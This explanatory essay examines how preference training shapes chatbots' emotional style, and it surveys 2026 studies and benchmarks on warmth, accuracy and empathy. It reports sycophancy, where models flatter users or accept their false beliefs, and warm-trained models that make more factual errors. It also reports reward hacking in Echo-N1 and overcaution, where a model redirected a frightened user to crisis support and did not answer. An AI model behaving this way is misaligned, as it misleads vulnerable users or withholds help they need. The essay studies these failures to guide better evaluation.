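Developers cannot write the right reply to every situation in advance, so they teach a model much of its emotional style by rewarding the replies that people prefer. That style depends on who those people are and what they know when they choose.

### How a preference becomes a habit

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, divide into three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good replies. Raters then read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply. Finally, developers train the original model to write replies that score highly without straying too far from how it wrote before.

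In an invented case, raters compare two replies to the job-seeker. They are identical except that one opens with "My heart sank when I read this", and raters prefer that one 60% of the time. Under a widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the two scores then differ by:

ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a gap. In an idealised version of the last stage, the odds of the higher-scoring reply grow by a factor of e^(β × gap), where β is how hard the training pushes for high scores. If the model used that opening half the time before, and β is 5, the odds become:

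(0.60 / 0.40)^5 ≈ 7.6, or about 88% of replies

A mild preference among raters has become a regular pattern in the model's replies. A similar process may have helped produce the template that many supportive replies follow.

In Seitz's experiments, similar phrases made a chatbot seem less authentic to the people using it. If such users preferred the opening only 45% of the time, the same training would cut its use to 27%. Paid raters may know that a machine wrote the replies, but they are reading about a stranger's trouble, and a phrase that sounds kind to them may sound hollow to the person it addresses. Ratings from readers who think a human wrote the reply would be an even worse guide to how users would respond.

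Raters who compare single replies also can't penalise repetition, so a stock phrase may win its comparison every time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also worry that stressful working conditions change what raters reward, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test. Random errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a shared preference for quick reassurance could remain if the whole workforce is strained in the same way. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from screening harmful content, not from comparing supportive replies.

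### From comfort to agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. Raters seem to encourage it. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. If replies that accept a false belief score higher on average than replies that correct it, training will tend to make agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues often found such gaps in scores, and the models' behaviour drifted in every experimental set-up.

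Their analysis also suggests why training is especially likely to amplify agreement in emotional support. If a model almost never accepts a particular falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat, training has little agreement to amplify. But when a woman writes that her sister ruined the wedding on purpose, the model has only her account and might agree or disagree, so a small bias in the scores can have a large effect.

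A rater may also prefer a reply because it says "Of course you're hurt", even though the next sentence claims that the sister meant to cause the hurt. The reward model learns only that the rater preferred this reply. It may take many comparisons between replies that comfort without taking sides and replies that do both before the model's scores distinguish comforting from taking sides.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before this stage of training. That leaves any sycophancy the model already had. The penalty would also be hard to apply in the wedding case, because developers would need to know whether the woman's belief is false.

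### Training models to be warmer

Training a model to sound warm might also make it sycophantic, even if developers never reward agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound warmer, and trained each model on the result. According to the study's first release, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact but to validate the user's feelings, write as if to "a trusted friend" and suggest "ongoing rapport".

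The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with checkable answers. One example in the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this claim a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

In some versions, the researchers added a line about the user's feelings, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

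| What the message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract mentions rises in error rate of 10 to 30 points, but when users only asked a question, the average rise was below 9 points on each of the four tests. Errors rose more when users expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no reliable difference. The sadness result matters most for machine empathy because the warm models lost the most accuracy with the users who had the most reason to want comfort.

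Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests as often. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rates were still 7.0 points higher. The team also trained three of the original models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

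### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that further training can cause this kind of damage whatever the tone. They trained three small models on conversations from the same public collection, with the original replies unchanged, and these models often lost as much accuracy as the warm versions. Llama's score on the test of common falsehoods fell by 9 points with either kind of training.

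The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on their three largest models, while all three models in the reply have about 8 billion parameters. Almost any retraining may harm small models, while training for warmth in particular may harm larger ones. For some tests, including those on common falsehoods and medicine, the reply also used multiple-choice questions, which give a model less room to soften its answer than the open questions Ibrahim and colleagues asked.

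Neither experiment with uniform warmth tests calibration, because the training applied the same tone to a coding question and a bereavement. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues went on to train models that change tone with the task. The examples were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm with mistaken opinions, professional for medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support. Honesty here means that a model doesn't contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and another model scored the empathy of replies to mental health questions:

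| | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone fitted to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: honesty (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen: honesty | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek: honesty | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Llama: empathy score | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| Qwen: empathy score | 3.95 | 3.56 | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek: empathy score | 3.55 | 3.64 | 3.58 |

Models trained to fit their tone to the task were more honest than models trained to be warm everywhere, and almost as empathic. But two of the three were still less honest than before any training, and Qwen was less empathic. Sycophancy hardly changed. Llama resisted users' opinions 3.7% of the time before training and 9.6% after, so it still agreed with them more than 90% of the time.

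Instructions alone can also help. When the team told GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere, its score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts produced the best trivia score of any instruction they tried. But Llama did better at mathematics when told to be warm everywhere, so a prompt's effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

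A model can also be too careful with feelings. When the team added emotional lines before or after factual questions, the untrained Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%. Sometimes it pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering, though someone frightened about a drug interaction, for example, still needs information about it.

The researchers assigned each example a tone based on the dataset it came from, so every medical question got a professional tone. This method is too coarse for a message that contains both a medical question and a fear of dying.

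### Rewarding more than one reply

Some newer work scores how a conversation develops. *MICA* (2026) uses simulated users who start with unmet needs for understanding, shared feeling and active help, and it scores each reply by how much it reduces those needs. A reply that lowers a very distressed user's level of need from 9 to 6 earns 3 points, while a clumsy reply that raises a calmer user's level from 2 to 3 loses 1 point. Scoring only the final levels would rank the clumsy reply higher, because 3 is lower than 6.

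A user's needs also change during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises reward schemes that apply the same criteria to every turn, since a user may want reassurance at first, then understanding, and only later advice.

A model can still exploit a better scoring method. In *Echo-N1* (2025), training against a simple numerical reward led to severe reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving in the way developers intended. Comparing each reply with a reference answer and grading it only pass or fail made training more robust. A simulated user is also a model, so it may respond well to phrases that would irritate a person.

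### Measures made for conversations

The seven categories in *SENSE-7* cover only what a user can observe in a chatbot's replies. Three are recognising the user's feelings (affective understanding), recognising their goals and point of view (cognitive understanding), and responding in a way that suits them (response appropriateness). The other four are showing concern (prosocial expression), showing curiosity (interest), attending to personal circumstances (contextual understanding) and using earlier details (relational continuity). One participant felt heard when the chatbot remembered that they had been cutting their dog's walks short.

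Participants usually gave a reply similar scores in all seven categories, though 8.4% of the fully rated replies were rated poor in one category and good in another. When asked what matters most, participants most often put cognitive understanding first. One wrote, "Answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful."

The data cover only the 109 of the 151 people who started who finished at least five conversations, so those who found the chatbot useless may have dropped out. Training a model to score well on these categories could also teach it to say things it can't easily say honestly, such as "I really care about your well-being", one of the example replies for prosocial expression.

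The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 2024, has the same problem. Users rate each item on a 101-point slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six items measure emotional responsiveness, including "The system expressed emotions", and four measure understanding and trust, including "I trusted the system". A chatbot might score higher on the first of these quoted items by saying its heart sank, and on the second by flattering users. The supportive "thinking" statement that Cox and colleagues tested alone raised scores on this scale.

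Empathy scores may also mean different things in different countries. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese version of the scale with 400 people across an English and a Chinese sample. Both groups rated an empathic system about equally, but the Chinese participants rated a non-empathic one substantially higher. A chatbot's warmth would therefore seem to add less in China, even if people there liked the warm version just as much.

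### What the 2026 benchmarks leave out

In *HEART* (2026), people and 16 models wrote the next supportive message in the same 300 conversations. Judges who didn't know the sources preferred the model's message 46.8% of the time and the human's 35.8%; the rest were ties. The human writers used a wider range of strategies. In the 20 conversations where the person seeking help was angry or resistant, human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat their reassurance. Outsiders did the judging, so the benchmark doesn't measure how the person seeking help felt. One of the two top-rated models also belongs to Hippocratic AI, which helped create the benchmark.

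*HEART* also tested whether models can replace human judges. The models agreed with people on 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. But where opinion was divided and a model disagreed with the human verdict, the model was more likely to favour generic warmth. Using such a judge to train another model could therefore make that model's replies more formulaic.

Automatic scores can do worse than chance. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tested the warmth score that Ibrahim and colleagues had used to monitor their models during training. It picked the reply that people found more empathic only 31% of the time, while chance would give 50%. This is a good reason not to treat warm wording as a measure of empathy. It doesn't undermine the earlier study, which was about warmth and confirmed with human raters that the trained models sounded warmer.

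*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell what a particular person wants. Eleven Americans had 200 conversations with LLMs, rated the replies and wrote the ones they would have liked. Eleven models then predicted which of two replies the person preferred. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models tended, if anything, to rank the replies in the wrong order. A model's ability at one skill, such as naming emotions, was a poor predictor of its ability at the others, so a single empathy score can hide a serious weakness.

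The models were also worse at tracking the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis. Only five participants had one, so the finding needs to be replicated, but it would be a serious weakness in a chatbot for emotional support. Unlike most studies, *AttuneBench* uses real recipients who knew they were talking to a machine, but it does not cover what happened to them afterwards.

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) focuses on safety. One model plays people seeking help, using 34 personas and 140 starting situations, and another scores the whole conversation on 19 measures, including crisis handling and cultural adaptation. Developers can therefore test how a model responds to a suicidal crisis without putting anyone at risk. But because no real users take part, the test can't show whether a conversation would make someone feel better or lead them to call a friend.

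### A test plan for calibration

A fair test would give people different versions of one model, all honestly labelled as AI, and follow them for at least a month. One version would fit its empathy to the situation, from working out what the person wants to suggesting who else could help. The others would be warm everywhere, plain, or deliberately mismatched. Each part of the test guards against a different mistake:

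| Part of the test | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| People with their own troubles, who know that a machine is replying | Rewarding phrases that outsiders like and users discount |
| Technical tasks, health worries, quarrels and bereavements | Passing a model that is warm everywhere because every test message was sad |
| A plain version with the same help but no expressions of empathy | Giving empathy the credit for good advice |
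| A mismatched version, with as much warmth in the wrong places | Confusing the right amount of warmth overall with the right fit |
| Repeated sessions | Choosing a template that pleases only at first |
| Accuracy of beliefs | Comforting people by agreeing with them |
| Contact with friends and family in later weeks | Replacing human company without noticing |
| Regret, some weeks later | Mistaking gratitude in the moment for good advice |

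A well-fitted model will probably also be less warm on average, so people might prefer it to the model that is warm everywhere just because they dislike effusive chatbots. The mismatched version, which would give the programmer condolences and the bereaved man the brisk list, would help rule this out. The study would show that fitting empathy to context helps only if the well-fitted model also did better than this version. Everyone would need the same crisis support whichever version they used, and people in immediate danger shouldn't take part.

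Beliefs about medicine are easy to check, and the test should include questions from people who are sad or frightened. Accounts of a quarrel are harder to check because there is no answer key. One solution is to recruit both people in a quarrel, such as two sisters. Each sister would privately write down what she thinks happened and what she wanted. One of them would then discuss the quarrel with the chatbot, and would guess what the other had written both before and after that conversation. The chatbot would fail if it soothed her but made her guesses less accurate, however highly she rated it.

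Researchers could measure contact with other people through a short daily question about whom the person had talked to or eaten with. Measuring regret requires more specific questions than whether the chatbot was helpful, such as whether the person would send the same angry message again or wishes they had told the chatbot less.

The test should also include the diary group that the French loneliness trial lacked, and record beforehand who wanted to talk to an AI.

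These outcomes need very different numbers of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a common approximation is:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.4 in how empathic the replies seem would take about 100 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in loneliness, about the size found when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, would take 1,600. A small trial could therefore show that people like a model but would be unlikely to detect that it makes them lonelier.

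Developers should decide before the trial which harms would rule out a version of the model, such as users holding less accurate beliefs or spending less time with other people. If they instead combine all the outcomes into one score, a version could score well by comforting people even if it leaves them misinformed.
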